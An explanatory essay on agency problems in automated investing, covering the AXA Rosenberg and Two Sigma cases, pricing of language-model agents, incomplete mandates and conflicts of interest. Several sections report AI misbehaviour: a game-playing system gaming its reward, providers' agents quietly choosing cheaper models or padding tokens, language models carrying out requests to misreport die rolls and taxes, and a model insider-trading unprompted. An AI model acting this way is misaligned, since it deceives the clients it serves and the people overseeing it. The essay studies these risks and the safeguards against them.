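AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a computer model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One component rated companies on their earnings and valuation, another estimated risks, and a third, the optimizer, balanced the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio. Barr Rosenberg, the group's co-founder and chairman, had written the original program.

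The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, described what went wrong in two 2011 orders, first *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* and then *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg*. The firms and Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

In April 2007 the group's research company began using a new risk component. Two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert the decimals, so a 3% risk that arrived as 0.03 would count for a hundredth of what it should. The error effectively switched off the model's control of the risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to a particular industry or country. The company ran simulations before the launch but did not find the error, and nobody independent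 of the two programmers checked their work.

An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with its planned successor, and he wanted to fix it at once. Rosenberg told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and leave the error in place until the new version was ready. When the employee asked whether the group's chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no.

Clients were already complaining that their portfolios did badly and held too much of certain industries. In July the firm told one client that market volatility was to blame, and in August it told a mutual fund client that the disabled risk controls were working. A team in London had been testing the model because of the complaints and was close to finding the error by August. In early September some of the research staff admitted the error. On 24 September the investment committee approved a change that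 fixed the American portfolios, although some of its members did not know about the error. When a director asked about the model's poor performance at a board meeting in early October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

The chief executive found out in late November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. The firm had repaired the remaining portfolios by then, but it did not inform the SEC until 31 March 2010, at the end of the day examiners arrived at its offices. It told its clients on 15 April, more than nine months after the discovery.

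The error affected 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each. The firms agreed to reimburse clients for the full loss and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid a $2.5 million penalty, and the SEC barred him from the industry. He had owned or controlled 21% of the group and received sizeable payouts from its advisory fees, so he stood to gain as long as unhappy clients stayed. The SEC made no finding about his motive.

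Clients could hardly have detected the error from returns alone. It was in place during the financial crisis, when a great many funds lost money and chance affected returns so much that volatility was a believable explanation. Industry exposure was a much better signal in Holmström's sense, because overexposure to one industry shows up whether the market rises or falls. Clients noticed the overexposure, but they had no way to trace it to the code.

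The firm's rules required staff to report to top management any breakdown of risk controls that caused a loss of $25,000 or more. But only Rosenberg and a small circle of trusted employees, none of whom had compliance duties, had full access to the code. The duty to report the error therefore fell to the people he had told to keep quiet about it.

The case includes two failures of effort. The missing check in 2007 may have been carelessness, but the silence in 2009 was deliberate. The loss figure covers both periods, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the silence.

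Automation did make the damage easier to measure afterwards. Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, estimated how much extra exposure the error had created in each account in each month, and its effect on returns. The effect of research that a human manager never did would be much harder to estimate.

### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, also relies on computer models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, an employee, secretly altered at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023 to raise his own pay. Wu allegedly told the firm that these models made original forecasts, but his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of its existing models.

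A copied forecast is about as accurate as the original, so the copy looks like good work but adds nothing. It can also lead a system that counts it as independent confirmation to bet too much on the same idea. The SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended, and cost certain clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid them. Hedgeweek's *Ex-Two Sigma quant charged with model manipulation in $170m fraud case* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, puts Wu's 2022 pay package at $23 million. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges on 11 September 2025, the day the SEC filed its complaint.

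Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma values rogue researcher gains and losses at $620m*, citing unnamed Wall Street Journal sources, reports gains of $450 million in funds where employees invest alongside outsiders, and losses of $170 million that fell largely on clients. The split need not have been deliberate, but anyone at the firm who looked only at the net result would have seen a $280 million gain and had little reason to investigate.

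Two Sigma was Wu's principal and its clients' agent, and it failed as an agent too. In January 2025 it settled with the SEC over weaknesses in its models that it had known about and not fixed. Sanjay Wadhwa, the acting director of the SEC's enforcement division, criticized it for "doing nothing for years." Investment Executive reports that Two Sigma's two advisory firms agreed to a combined penalty of $90 million without admitting or denying the findings.

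Results-based pay was part of the problem here. In the standard model the agent can raise output only by working, but Wu could apparently also raise the measure of his output by tampering with it. If measured output is

$$x=e+m+\varepsilon$$

where $m$ is manipulation, a larger share $b$ rewards $m$ exactly as much as $e$, and the principal gets nothing for $m$. The best share is then smaller than the formula gives, unless the firm also makes tampering difficult.

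Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that an agent whose pay depends on the easily measured part of a job will neglect the rest. At a firm that trades by computer, forecast accuracy is easy to measure, and most of the remaining work is code reviews and access controls. Those controls cost money and slow researchers down, while the losses they prevent would fall mainly on clients. Two Sigma eventually paid for its clients' losses, but only after someone had discovered them.

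### An agent that picks its own model

Providers of language-model agents have a new way to save effort. For each request, they or their software can choose which model to run and how long it may reason. Clients usually can't tell how much work went into the answer they get.

Companies that sell access to models generally charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) argue in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that this creates a severe moral hazard, because the firm earns more when the model is wordy or overthinks an easy problem. The firm can also save money by using a cheaper, weaker model without telling clients.

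Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and pays $6 to supply them. The provider earns 40 cents on a search for little-known AI suppliers that needs 100,000 tokens. If the model uses 500,000 tokens, the provider earns $2, and a client who has only the list of companies and the bill can't tell how many tokens the search needed. If the provider switches to a model that costs it $1 per million tokens and still charges $10, it earns 90 cents on the same 100,000-token search.

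Sreenivas and Larson propose paying for quality instead. The agent receives a share $\alpha$ of the value of the result and pays for its own computing. They measure quality as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and assume that it rises with the number of tokens $x$ but levels off:

$$q_m(x)=M_m\left(1-e^{-k_mx}\right)$$

$M_m$ is the highest accuracy that model $m$ can reach and $k_m$ is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs $c_m$, measured in the same units as quality, the agent's profit is $\alpha q_m(x)-c_mx$. It should keep buying tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns, which gives

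$$x^*_m=\frac{1}{k_m}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau_m},\qquad \tau_m=\frac{c_m}{M_mk_m}$$

Below a share of $\tau_m$, the model isn't worth running at all. Above it, the agent's profit is

$$U_m(\alpha)=M_m\left[\alpha-\tau_m-\tau_m\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau_m}\right]$$

Suppose the agent can choose between a cheap model and a better one that costs more per token. The cheap model usually becomes worth running at a lower share than the better one, and is more profitable at low shares. As the share rises, the better model's extra accuracy earns the agent more, until the two models are equally profitable at some share $\theta$, the switching threshold. The agent runs the cheap model below $\theta$ and the better one above it.

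The two exceptions are when the better model is so efficient that it is more profitable at every share, and when it is so expensive that the agent would not use it even at a share of 100%.

Many models also use some tokens before they produce any correct answers. Sreenivas and Larson add these tokens as a fixed cost, which tends to raise the threshold.

They fitted these curves to six small open models, using 2,962 competition maths problems and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. On the maths problems, the smaller of two Llama models levels off at 50% accuracy and the larger at 82%. With the larger model's price per token set at four times the smaller's, the switching threshold is 36.7%. Putting their fitted values into their formulas shows what a client could achieve with this pair:

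| Arrangement | Agent's share | Model used | Accuracy | Left for the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best contract for the small model | 13.7% | Small | 43% | 37.2 |
| Lowest share that triggers the switch | 36.7% | Large | 70% | 44.6 |
| Client can insist on the large model | 22.7% | Large | 63% | 49.0 |

The last column shows what the client keeps after the agent's share, in percentage points of accuracy. Her best option is to give the agent a 36.7% share. If she could check which model was running, she could reduce that share to 22.7% and keep 4.4 points more, so she should pay at most 4.4 points for proof of the model's identity. Robinhood's in-app agents partly address this by letting the customer pick the model, but the amount of reasoning remains a hidden choice.

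Sreenivas and Larson then tested whether learning programs would find these contracts by trial and error. In each of 2,000 rounds, a program in the agent's role received a random share and chose a model and a token budget for 16 questions. With the two Llama models on maths, it learned to switch at a share of 40.9% instead of 36.7%. The gaps for other pairs were typically within 10 to 15%. A program in the principal's role tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds against a trained agent and settled close to the predicted best share.

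One exception was a pair of models in which the more accurate one was expensive. A DeepSeek model could reach 75% on the maths problems, compared with 50% for the small Llama, but it cost 50% more per token and used almost 1,000 tokens before it got anything right. The agent never learned to use the DeepSeek model, whatever share it received.

They also put three larger language models in the agent's role, with instructions to maximise profit and a record of the last 20 decisions. All three chose the better model more often as the share rose. But two used it more than was profitable below the threshold, and all three bought too few tokens. A language model told to pursue profit by whoever runs it can therefore respond to a payment it has no desire for, though it may do so imperfectly.

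None of these tests involved investing or real providers. They show that the predicted contract can be learned under the accuracy curves and prices the researchers set, but not that companies switch models in this way when clients pay by use. The theory also assumes that the tasks are similar, that the agent knows what a good result is worth to the client, and that the agent is indifferent to risk.

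For investing, the most doubtful assumption is that the client can see the quality of each result. In the basic model, she can do this at no cost. Sreenivas and Larson also consider a fixed cost of checking, which doesn't change the best share but can make the arrangement not worth having. They leave tasks without a known right answer, such as choosing stocks, to future work. A maths answer can be checked immediately, but it may take years to learn whether a portfolio of AI suppliers was a good choice, and luck will account for much of the result.

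A large share leaves the provider's pay more exposed to luck, which is a drawback for any provider that dislikes risk. In the example at the start of this section, this limited the best share to one third. That example and the Llama case are modeled too differently for an exact comparison, but a share of one third would be below the 36.7% that the Llama pair requires, so the provider would keep running the cheap model.

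## Instructions that leave things out

A thoroughly tested system running the best model can still lose a client's money because of something she forgot to mention. Suppose her whole mandate is "grow my savings, moderate risk". It doesn't cover when she will need the money, what she owes, or how large a loss counts as moderate. If shares fall 25% in a month, the system could reasonably interpret her instructions as telling it to sell, hold or buy more.

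Her mandate is an incomplete contract, meaning it does not specify what to do in every case that can arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) contrasts this with a complete contingent contract, which is enforceable and fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. People can hardly ever write such a contract. Even a seemingly complete promise, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

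Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case, and others because covering it would have taken too long. People also leave out conditions that no outsider could verify, such as "sell if I'm really frightened", because they are useless in a contract. Other gaps are deliberate, left by people who expect to know more later and renegotiate. The client's five words probably have gaps of all these kinds. She never thought about currencies, didn't bother to list her debts, can't describe her tolerance for loss in a way anyone could check, and plans to revise everything if she buys a house.

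A longer mandate helps, but it can go out of date overnight. Kurz and colleagues give the example of a client with €1.2 million in liquid assets who owes 1.4 million Swiss francs. On 14 January 2015 the debt was worth €1,165,695, so an instruction to keep €1.2 million available for the payment was adequate. The franc jumped the next day, raising the debt to €1,361,868 and leaving him €161,868 short.

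### Who fills the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. Its designers get the scores right for the situations they thought about, but the scores may be wrong in others. For example, OpenAI trained a system to earn points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors routine and largely unavoidable.

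People and automated systems act differently when their instructions don't cover a situation. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she would otherwise expect to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty. Law and custom have added an implied term to her contract. A robot that learned to move boxes in an empty room, with a reward only for boxes, will knock the vase over.

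A human adviser would fill in what the five-word mandate leaves out, as the worker does with her contract. He would ask about debts because his profession expects it, and keep some money in cash because a client or regulator might later ask why he hadn't.

A language model is somewhere between the adviser and the robot. Developers train it on much writing about prudent investing, so it may well suggest an emergency fund without being asked. But it fills gaps in its instructions with whatever its training made likely, which may not match professional custom. Kurz and colleagues warn that such learned defaults can fill gaps silently and then affect later decisions. A client who receives a finished portfolio can't see which parts follow her instructions and which are the model's guesses.

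Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that building a fixed set of norms into the system would not solve this, because the right norm depends on the circumstances. Breaking a vase is acceptable if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients. Similarly, holding six months' spending in cash is sensible for a freelancer but probably wasteful for someone with a secure pension. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) still leave open the question of when AI agents should fill gaps in people's stated preferences and when they should defer to the people themselves.

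Economists' usual answer to gaps in contracts between people is to settle in advance who decides what the contract doesn't cover. A client formally keeps that right, since she can overrule or disconnect the system. But Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whose 1997 model Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, distinguish formal authority, the right to impose one's choice, from real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. A system that trades while its client is asleep has real authority during that time because she can't intervene.

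### A return target that omits liquidity

Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says a very common mistake is "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about". Liquidity, the ability to turn holdings into cash quickly and without a large loss, is easy to omit. A client sees her returns on every statement but may not notice that she lacks liquidity until she needs the money.

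Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 argument about easily measured work shows how much such an omission can cost when the agent is human. Consider an adviser with two tasks, raising returns, which the client can measure, and keeping her money accessible, which she can't. He will happily spend 40 hours a year on her account for a fixed fee, and since he doesn't care how he divides them, he does as she asks. If he spends $t_1$ hours on returns and $t_2$ on liquidity, his work is worth

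$$V=\sqrt{t_1t_2}$$

to her. Twenty hours on each task gives a value of 20. Now she adds a bonus for returns. An hour spent on returns earns him something and an hour spent on liquidity earns him nothing, so he moves all his time to returns. Even if the bonus persuades him to work 60 hours, the value falls to $\sqrt{60\times0}=0$. She does better with no bonus at all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell the original paper's example of teachers, who may deserve a fixed salary because pay tied to test scores would make them neglect creative problem-solving.

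The example is extreme because it assumes that the two tasks compete for the same hours, that the adviser does some work without a bonus, and that neither task is worth anything to the client without the other. If the client hired someone else to manage liquidity, a bonus for returns would do much less harm.

Software doesn't divide up a working day or work for a bonus, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. But the client's money is also limited, and a euro in an investment that is hard to sell is not available as cash. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that limited resources are enough to cause the same distortion.

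In their model, the client's welfare $U(s)$ depends on $L$ attributes of the state of the world $s$, and she wants more of each. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which combinations are possible. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the system increases it as far as the constraint allows. If the system reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the objective has fallen to its minimum. If liquidity, for example, were missing from the objective but still above its minimum, the system could exchange a little of it for more return, so it would not have finished.

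That outcome is not always bad for the client, since the minimum may be quite tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when it must be bad. The set

$$\{s: C(s)\le 0\ \text{and}\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

has to be compact for every level of welfare $u$. Loosely, this means that pushing too far in any direction is either impossible or harmful. If so, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the system eventually pushes the client's welfare below any level one cares to name. The theorem holds for any incomplete objective and any method of optimisation. The compactness condition usually holds when each further gain in an attribute matters less to the client or costs more of something else.

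A hypothetical client has €100,000 to divide between cash, which earns 3%, and a private credit fund, which earns 8%. There is a 40% chance that she will have to pay a €30,000 bill at the end of the year. Selling the fund in a hurry costs her 25 cents for every euro she raises. She tells the system to maximise expected return and doesn't mention the bill.

| Amount in the fund | Expected return | Expected cost of forced sales | Left for the client |
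|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €5,500 | €0 | €5,500 |
| €70,000 | €6,500 | €0 | €6,500 |
| €85,000 | €7,250 | €1,500 | €5,750 |
| €100,000 | €8,000 | €3,000 | €5,000 |

The system puts everything in the fund, and she ends up worse off than if she had stayed at €50,000. The first €20,000 it moves helps her, so if she reviewed the account at that point, she would conclude that her instruction was good. Beyond €70,000, each additional €1,000 adds €50 of expected return and €100 of expected costs.

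The damage stops there because cash cannot fall below zero. If the system is also allowed to borrow at 6%, it borrows as much as it can, because it expects to earn 2% after interest on each borrowed euro it puts in the fund. The client then has no cash and owes money to a lender who may demand repayment. Forbidding borrowing limits the damage even from omissions that nobody has noticed.

The theorem assumes that the system pursues its objective to the limit, which is its least realistic assumption for the products now on sale. A robo-adviser chooses from a few model portfolios and can't go beyond the riskiest of them. A language model told to maximise return may not push that far either. FINRA's 2026 report still warns that a poorly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm the investor, according to Finder, a personal finance site.

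### Omissions in a simulated mandate

Some omissions would leave even a perfect system unable to tell which choice is right. Kurz and colleagues describe an entrepreneur with €4 million to invest after selling his business. One portfolio keeps €1.2 million liquid and another keeps €2 million. The first suits him better if he has to pay €200,000 within a year, but only the second is adequate if he has to pay €1.8 million. If he doesn't disclose the payment, the system receives the same information in both cases and has no basis for choosing differently unless it obtains that fact.

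They then simulated the whole chain from client to manager to system. The four mandates covered the proceeds of a business sale, a retiree drawing down savings, a debt in a foreign currency, and a portfolio concentrated in a few holdings. Each mandate had an original and a corrected figure for what the client owed, giving eight decision states. In each state, an optimiser chose either one of three portfolios with one of three levels of service, or a reference service that held cash. It weighed the client's expected wealth, risk and quality of service against the manager's income and quality of service.

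The researchers changed one part of the instructions at a time and judged the resulting choices against the original mandate.

| Change to the instructions | Result in the eight states |
|---|---|
| None | All eight choices as intended |
| Client's debt left out and treated as zero | Two choices broke the liquidity requirement |
| Manager's terms left out, with free labour and 100 hours of supervision assumed | Two choices needed more supervision than the manager could provide |
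| Weight on the client's outcome lowered to 35% | Four choices changed, all still within the rules |

The optimiser followed its instructions correctly every time, so a test of whether it did so would have found nothing wrong. The four choices that the wrong weight changed are probably the hardest to catch, because they broke no rule.

Even the intended weights were easy to misread. They gave the client's outcome between 85% and 98% of the total, which sounds as if the client came first. But the formula measured her outcome in units of 10% of her initial wealth and the manager's in units of 1%. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the client, one euro for the manager therefore counted as much as

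$$\frac{10(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

euros for her. At 85%, that is €1.76. The next table compares each choice with the one that would have been best for the client.

| Mandate | Client's weight | Value of a manager's euro in client euros | Cost to client | Gain to manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sale | 95% | 0.53 | €0 | €0 |
| Retirement | 90% | 1.11 | €1,190 | €3,062 |
| Foreign-currency debt | 85% | 1.76 | €2,264 | €10,381 |
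| Concentrated holdings | 98% | 0.20 | €1,178 | €6,656 |

In the last three mandates, the optimiser kept the portfolio that was best for the client but chose a higher level of service. The client's loss is the drop in her score on the formula, converted to euros. The formula includes risk and service, so the loss isn't simply money missing from her account.

Kurz and colleagues also calculated how the choices would have turned out with the exchange rates and bond yields of 2022. On average the client did €77,967 worse than with the reference service, while the manager earned €8,816 more. The worst scenario in the instructions was a rise in yields of 1.5 percentage points, but the five-year yield rose from about −0.48% to 2.45%. The manager's figure would have been the same in any year because it didn't depend on markets, but the client's figure reflects one very bad year for bonds and growth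 scenarios that the researchers made up.

Constructed cases like these can show how an omission leads to a bad choice, but not how often clients leave out a debt or what it usually costs them. The researchers invented the mandates, preferences and fees and decided what to omit, so two failures in eight is not an estimate of any real failure rate. They also made the gaps easier to find than they would be in practice. They gave a language model a list of the facts it needed and told it whom to ask for each, and it reached the right decision in all 32 test conditions, whichever of three styles of instruction it received. The simulation did not test whether a model would notice a missing fact that no form covers, such as a client's approaching divorce, which may matter just as much.

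### Lobstar Wilde

On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent all the cryptocurrency it held to a stranger on X. According to Finder, it was trying to send a small tip. An OpenAI employee had built the bot, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

Several parts of this story are uncertain. The bot supplied the figure of about a quarter of a million dollars for the transfer's value. Finder doesn't explain how anyone knows that the bot intended a small tip, and a program's account of its own intentions is weak evidence. Finder calls the event "misreading a plain-language instruction" but gives no technical cause. If the bot decided to tip the stranger, there may have been no instruction to misread. It could equally have confused two units or relied on an outdated record of its balance.

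Whatever the cause, "make no mistakes" was a poor instruction. It didn't define a mistake or specify what the bot should do when uncertain, and a bot that has the wrong amount usually doesn't detect the error. A limit of $100 per transfer would have been far more useful, provided the wallet software, not the model, enforced it.

Finder concludes that the precautions it recommends to investors would not have stopped the transfer, because the bot wasn't a customer of the brokers Finder reviewed and nobody could have reacted in time. That is a good argument against relying on the activity feed, but not against setting a limit in advance, which works however fast the bot is.

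### When vagueness suits the principal

Principals sometimes leave things out because it suits them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that someone who knows about a missing case may keep quiet because raising it would reveal private information. For example, a client might not mention a case that would reveal a debt to her manager. Vague instructions can also make wrongdoing easier to deny, so a manager who would never write "mislead the clients" may be comfortable writing "hit the target".

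*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use vague instructions in this way. In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program by writing rules for what to report after each roll, choosing a set of honest or dishonest examples to train it, or turning a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those offered it accepted.

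| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through rules | About 75% |
| Through examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal | About 15% |

To cheat with rules, a participant has to write that a one should become a six, while a participant using the dial only has to set it toward profit. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating morally easier because the participant never has to put the dishonest act into words. They classified dial users rather strictly, counting anyone who moved it a single step away from accuracy as partly dishonest, but the main results also held when they compared the numbers reported. Deniability doesn't easily explain the unexpected drop from 95% to 75%, because writing a dishonest rule is about as explicit as lying oneself.

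In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and language models. The writers described about a quarter of these instructions as asking for some cheating, which is close to the figure for rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people.

The human agents and the language models responded differently. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn money by following the instructions. The researchers then repeated the test with a tax task, in which participants earned income, an agent reported it, and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

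The models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to the models brokers offer now. The results on safeguards may hold for longer. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still complied in most cases after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction, worked best. But someone has to foresee the particular kind of misconduct to write such a ban, and contracts are incomplete largely because people can't foresee everything that might go wrong.

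Trading differs from these tasks because a trader can raise profit honestly, through better research or cheaper execution. Lying is the only way to earn more from a die roll, so "maximize profit" is nearly a request to cheat there, but it is an ordinary instruction to a trader. The 15% figure is therefore not evidence that most clients who set a profit goal want fraud. The participants could also earn at most 60 cents from the die, and they had no compliance department or career to worry about. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out social complications such as collusion, and that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The tax task is closer to finance because it has a victim and a familiar legal duty, and the models cheated less in it.

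The narrower result most likely to carry over is that a principal can profit from dishonesty she never requested if a target can be met honestly or dishonestly and she doesn't ask which. That risk is greater if the system may cheat unprompted, as a language model did in an experiment on insider trading. How a principal chooses an agent can have a similar effect. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could see how agents had reported earlier rolls preferred the dishonest ones. An investor who picks a trading agent by its past returns, without asking how it earned them, may also be favoring dishonest agents.

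Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative when their group faced a shared loss.

### Questions, limits and approval

The most direct remedy is for the system to ask. In the private credit example, the client's best choice without knowing about the bill is €70,000 in the fund, which leaves her €6,500. If she could find out for certain, she would keep €30,000 in cash only when she needed it, and would expect

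$$0.6\times8{,}000+0.4\times6{,}500=7{,}400$$

euros, so the answer is worth €900 to her. In the simulation by Kurz and colleagues, each question cost the client €75 and took half an hour of the manager's time, worth about €118. Asking is clearly worthwhile at those prices. But the manager bears more than half the cost and the client gets the benefit, so managers may well set up their systems to ask too little.

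Systems can also ask too many questions. In the simulation, one of the three instruction styles led the model to ask 26 questions, while the others led it to ask 20 for the same decisions. The six extra questions cost clients €450 and managers €672.

Kurz and colleagues found that a system that asks only when the answer could change its decision can miss questions it should ask if it considers each unknown separately. For instance, two possible bills of €20,000 would each fit within a €30,000 cash reserve, but together they would exceed it. A system that checks one bill at a time would not ask about either.

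Hard limits work even if nobody asks the right question. A rule that keeps €30,000 in cash protects the client against a tax bill, a leaking roof or a divorce, whether or not she thought of them. In a year when she doesn't need the cash, the rule costs her €1,500 in lost returns. Limits also remove some of the discretion that made delegation worthwhile. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that successful delegation needs enough discretion as well as aligned goals, which traditional agency theory tends not to emphasise. A ban on selling more than 5% of the portfolio in a day would prevent a panicked sale, but it would also prevent a justified sale of a large holding in a collapsing company.

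Brokers differ in the limits they offer. In Finder's comparison, Coinbase lets customers put an agent in a separate sub-account, cap its funds and trade sizes, and choose which assets it may use. Webull connects the agent to the main brokerage account, and its disclosures don't describe a separate one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a much stricter limit, under which the system must not change anything outside its objective. Any improvement in a well-chosen objective then makes the client better off. But few trades would raise her return without affecting her liquidity, taxes or currency exposure, and nobody can list everything the system should leave alone.

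Their other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always covers what the client currently cares about most. They prove that this works if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change things too quickly for the client to react. A robo-adviser that rebalances a few times a year can meet the second condition, but software that can replace a whole portfolio in a minute needs a limit on turnover to do so.

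Finally, a system can wait until it has the missing information or a person has approved the trade. Kurz and colleagues explain that EU rules already forbid a firm from recommending investments when it lacks necessary information about the client, whereas Swiss law requires the firm to tell her that it can't assess whether the investments suit her. Waiting also carries risk, because the client keeps whatever she already owns. If most of her money is in one company's shares, every week of delay leaves her exposed to a fall in their price.

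Approvals can also go out of date. In the procedure that Kurz and colleagues propose, any new evidence cancels an earlier approval, and the system must check its recommendation and ask for approval again. That takes more of the reviewer's time, but the client with the franc debt would have needed it, because a plan approved on 14 January was €161,868 short a day later.

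## Conflicts of interest built into the system

A client can write a thorough mandate, answer every question and approve every trade, and still do badly because the system also serves somebody else. Economists call it common agency when one agent acts for several principals whose interests differ. For example, a shop that stocks rival brands serves several manufacturers, each of which wants the best shelf. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston gave the idea its standard form in *Common Agency* (1986).

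At least five parties may have an interest in what a trading system does.

| Party | What it gains from | How its interest can enter the system |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Returns after costs, at a risk she can bear | Her mandate, and any fee that depends on the result |
| Provider | Fees, interest on clients' cash, payments for trades | Portfolio rules, default settings, the system prompt |
| Model developer | Charges for use, advertising, sales of its other products | Training, the system prompt, the choice of data sources |
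| Trading venue | Orders | Payments or discounts to whoever routes the orders |
| Product seller | Sales of its fund, share or token | Commissions, advertising, text written for models to read |

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the client types anything.

In the simplest version of the theory, each principal $i$ promises the agent a payment $t_i(a)$ that depends on the action $a$ it takes. An agent that cares only about money chooses the action with the largest total:

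$$\sum_i t_i(a)$$

For example, an adviser must choose fund A or fund B for a client. Fund A is worth $100 more to the client, and the seller of fund B earns $60 more if the client buys B. If the client and the seller can both make the adviser offers, the seller will pay up to $60 for the adviser to choose B. The client can get A by offering slightly more than that, and keeps nearly $40 of the benefit. But if the client pays the same flat fee either way, the seller can get the adviser to choose B for a dollar. The client then loses $100, the adviser and the seller gain $60 between them, and the three are $40 worse off in total. Retail clients usually pay a flat fee or none, and they rarely know what anyone else has offered.

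Bernheim and Whinston studied the harder case where the principals can't see the agent's actions. They proved that rival principals get an efficient action from the agent only if those principals could have reached the ideal outcome by acting together. When effort is hidden and the agent dislikes risk, even a single principal falls short of that ideal, so several rivals do too.

With a language model, the companies around it bid against one another, and the model receives the winner's interest as a rule, a default setting or a sentence in the system prompt.

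### Telling a conflict from a mistake

A conflict of interest and a misread instruction can produce the same trade. Suppose a client asks for low-fee funds and the system buys one that charges 0.9% a year. The model may have failed to account for the fee, or the provider may have set it to favor that fund because the seller pays the provider for sending it business.

A single purchase of a fund that pays the provider is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, but a thousand purchases would probably show whether one exists. Mistakes put some clients in funds that pay the provider and others in funds that don't, while a conflict consistently favors the funds that pay. The cleanest test is to change which funds pay the provider and keep everything else the same. If the system's choice follows the payment, the client's instructions were not the problem and rewriting them won't help.

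A mistake can also become a conflict of interest. The coding error at AXA Rosenberg seems to have been an accident that benefited nobody, but once the co-founder hid it, the firm was protecting itself at its clients' expense.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

How much automation reduces conflicts of interest depends on what was wrong with human advisers. Firms sometimes present it as a cure, on the grounds that a program earns no commission.

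In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained people, posing as clients, to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some clients brought a portfolio that chased recent returns, some held a lot of their employer's shares, and others held diversified, low-fee index funds. The advisers tended to encourage return-chasing, which raises an adviser's income. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already held the index funds and would have done well to keep them.

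*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), by Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero, shows that advice that looks self-interested can come from advisers' mistaken beliefs. The study used records of thousands of Canadian advisers' own accounts and those of their clients. The advisers traded often, chased returns and bought expensive active funds with their own money. After fees, both advisers and clients earned about 3% a year less than suitable benchmarks. The advisers continued to hold bad funds after leaving the industry, which suggests they weren't holding them just as a show for clients.

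Many advisers therefore seem to have believed the bad advice they gave. Their employers can still be at fault, since a firm that earns more from expensive funds has a strong incentive to hire and train people who believe in those funds.

Automation helps reduce the mistakes that human advisers make in good faith. A robo-adviser built on index funds doesn't chase returns, and its clients avoid the most expensive products, though they don't necessarily end up richer. Automation also removes the individual salesperson's commission. But the firm still has its own interests and writes the rules the system follows.

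### Schwab's cash

Charles Schwab, an American broker, launched a robo-adviser called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and charged no advisory fee for it. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab earned money from the portfolios' cash instead. It moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

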